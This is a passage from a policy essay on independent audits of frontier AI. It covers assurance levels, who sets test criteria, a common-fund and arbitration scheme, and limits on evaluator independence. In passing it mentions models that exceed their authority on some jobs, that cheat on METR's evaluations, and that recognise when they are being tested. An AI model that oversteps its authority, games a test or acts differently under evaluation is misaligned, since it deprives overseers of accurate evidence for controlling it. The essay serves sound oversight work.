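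This lets the Commission investigate without an invitation, which METR and Transluce cannot do. But an investigation after release may come too late to prevent harm, and the Commission needs staff or outside experts who can run the tests.

### Four levels of assurance

"Audit" can mean anything from reading a company's documents to searching its systems for signs of deception. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make the difference clear.

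| Level | What the auditor can establish | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on company information | The best existing practice, proposed as a baseline |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more private information and less trust in its statements | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | More than AAL-2, with fewer assumptions taken for granted | Not yet feasible |
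| AAL-4 | That the company is not deceiving the auditor in any significant way | Not yet feasible |

A company might claim that it monitors every use of its most capable model by its staff. An auditor at the lowest level might test the monitoring software the company provides. At the second level, the auditor could also compare the software's records with other internal evidence. At the fourth level, the auditor would have to rule out that the company had hidden a second copy of the model or altered the records.

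Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and to wait before moving between auditing and AI companies. They propose standard contract terms to make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor. They call for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors, and for a national body to approve and discipline them. Several contributors worked at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could expect more work if companies had to be audited, although contributors did not necessarily endorse every proposal.

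### Who should choose the measure and the pass mark

Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should be able to define the metrics and criteria, because otherwise they may only confirm that a company passed a test it chose. For example, an auditor who thinks a test's biology questions are too easy needs the freedom to write harder ones. The Illinois Act leaves this problem largely unsolved.

Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to supply evidence, while regulators and courts decide its consequences. Legislators would choose which risks and uses need an evaluation, and a standards body would set the minimum requirements for one. An evaluator may have the technical skill to find that a model exceeds its authority in 2% of jobs, but that skill does not entitle the evaluator to decide whether the public should accept that rate. Time-study engineers faced the same limit when they set rest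 allowances.

Testing a model and setting the pass mark are harder to separate than this suggests, because the choice of measure could determine whether a model passes. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, differed greatly depending on how cheating was treated. This is a reason to make auditors publish results under alternative scoring rules, as METR did, but not to let them set the pass mark too. An auditor could design the test under a public body's minimum rules, and that body could decide what result is good enough.

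### A common fund and a binding arbitrator

Under a plan that Kalkar and colleagues published in November 2026, AI developers would no longer choose their own auditors. A law would require AI companies to pay fees into a common fund, with larger fees for more complex evaluations. A separately governed administrator would collect the money and pay the independent verification organizations (IVOs). Kalkar and colleagues compare these fees to the ones drug companies have paid since 1992 to support the US Food and Drug Administration's reviews.

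For each evaluation, IVOs would submit a plan setting out the question, the methods and the evidence they needed. A committee would reject inadequate plans before comparing prices, and would assign the work by rotation or competition among the qualified bidders. The company could object to an IVO because of a documented conflict of interest or lack of qualifications, but it could not name a replacement. The IVO would be paid in stages as it completed the work, and its fee would not depend on what it found.

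Like the Gujarat experiment, this arrangement changes both who pays the IVO and who chooses it. Later checks on a sample of the IVOs' work would influence their future assignments, so they would have to satisfy the checkers instead of the client. Bidding could make IVOs dependent on the administrator, but a lottery among qualified IVOs would reduce that dependence.

The plan also provides a way to settle disputes over access that Illinois leaves open. If an IVO asked for the unedited reasoning of a model that only the company's staff use, and the company offered summaries instead, an arbitrator would decide whether the summaries were enough. The decision would bind both sides, as a labour arbitrator's does. If the evidence was still missing, the IVO could report that it was insufficient, so a company could not pass by withholding records that might make it fail.

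A company that disputed a finding could correct the fault and ask for a retest, or take a technical disagreement to a panel of one or more IVOs that had not taken part in the original work. This arrangement is modelled on a British system in which the financial regulator can order a review of a firm by a "skilled person". A protected reserve in the common fund would pay the panel, and neither the companies nor the first evaluator could veto its work. But in a small profession, panel members might hesitate to criticise a colleague who could later review their own findings.

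The plan is also slow and needs many new institutions. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that the designation body, the fund administrator, and the organisations that would certify evaluators or validate methods either do not exist or have no authority over IVOs. They say a leading company's releases are about two months apart on average. If bidding took three weeks, testing four and the company's reply two, the process would last nine weeks even without a dispute. Lawmakers could instead start with the common fund and the arbitrator, which address the companies' strongest forms of control, and apply them to yearly audits of whole companies.

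### Objections to the evaluators

The shortage of qualified auditors is a serious obstacle because the usual ways of securing independence make it worse. Most people who understand the leading models have worked for AI companies or their contractors, and a waiting period before they can audit excludes some of them. The Italian audit lottery showed that an auditor's independence does not always make up for knowing less. Brundage and colleagues suggest that several organisations could combine their staff for one audit. Kalkar and colleagues would test evaluators' skill, sometimes by adding a practice case to their ordinary work without telling them. These measures would help, but a law that required hundreds of audits next year would probably lead to many superficial ones.

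Evaluators may also share the developers' outlook even when no money passes between them. Kalkar and colleagues cite work at the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, describing "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and developers and similar views about which AI risks matter. These shared views probably affect what evaluators look for more than how strictly they judge, since someone who fears an AI catastrophe may be a very strict judge of a biological weapons test. Disclosing shareholdings would not reveal this bias, so a fund would need to choose evaluators with different backgrounds.

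Including more people may not be enough either if others control the framework and the computers. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* by Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) describes a 2025 exercise in which Kenya's AI Safety Institute wrote tasks about fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Britain and Singapore led the exercise and its main testing, and there is no record that Kenya ran the models. In the study's 12 African projects, evaluators who designed a test but did not control resources such as computing and model access were at most partly independent. A common fund could pay for computing, but the law would also have to secure access to the models.

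Critics of mandatory audits can point out that the methods are immature. SWE-bench and FrontierMath contained many faulty tasks, and some models can recognise when they are being tested. Kalkar and colleagues would require IVOs to say when no reliable method exists for a question, and would add obligations as methods improve. The immaturity of the methods is also the best argument for the narrow Illinois audit, because an auditor can already check whether a company ran the tests it promised, even if nobody can yet prove that those tests detect every danger. The risk is that the public will take a finding of compliance to mean that the model is safe.

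The laws' narrow focus on catastrophe is easier to correct. In Illinois, the framework that auditors check covers incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, through AI help with weapons, cyberattacks or other crimes that an AI commits with little human supervision, or loss of control over the AI. Kalkar and colleagues report that a draft bill Anthropic offered to Congress used similar figures. A hiring system that wrongly rejected 10,000 applicants would fall far below both thresholds, even though each applicant might miss out on a job.

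It makes sense to begin with catastrophes, because nobody can compensate the victims afterwards as a court might compensate a rejected applicant. Discrimination and consumer law also cover some everyday harms already, and Kalkar and colleagues accept that existing rules or a company's own tests can sometimes be enough. But an audit of a developer's model cannot show what happens when an employer connects the model to the company's own records and hiring rules. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want evaluations of particular uses, so the same model might need an outside check when it screens job applicants but not when it drafts emails. Two of them run a project that tests AI in everyday conditions, so their proposal would also expand the market for their own kind of work. Even so, an outsider would examine the system that turned the applicants down, which does not happen under the Illinois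 audit.
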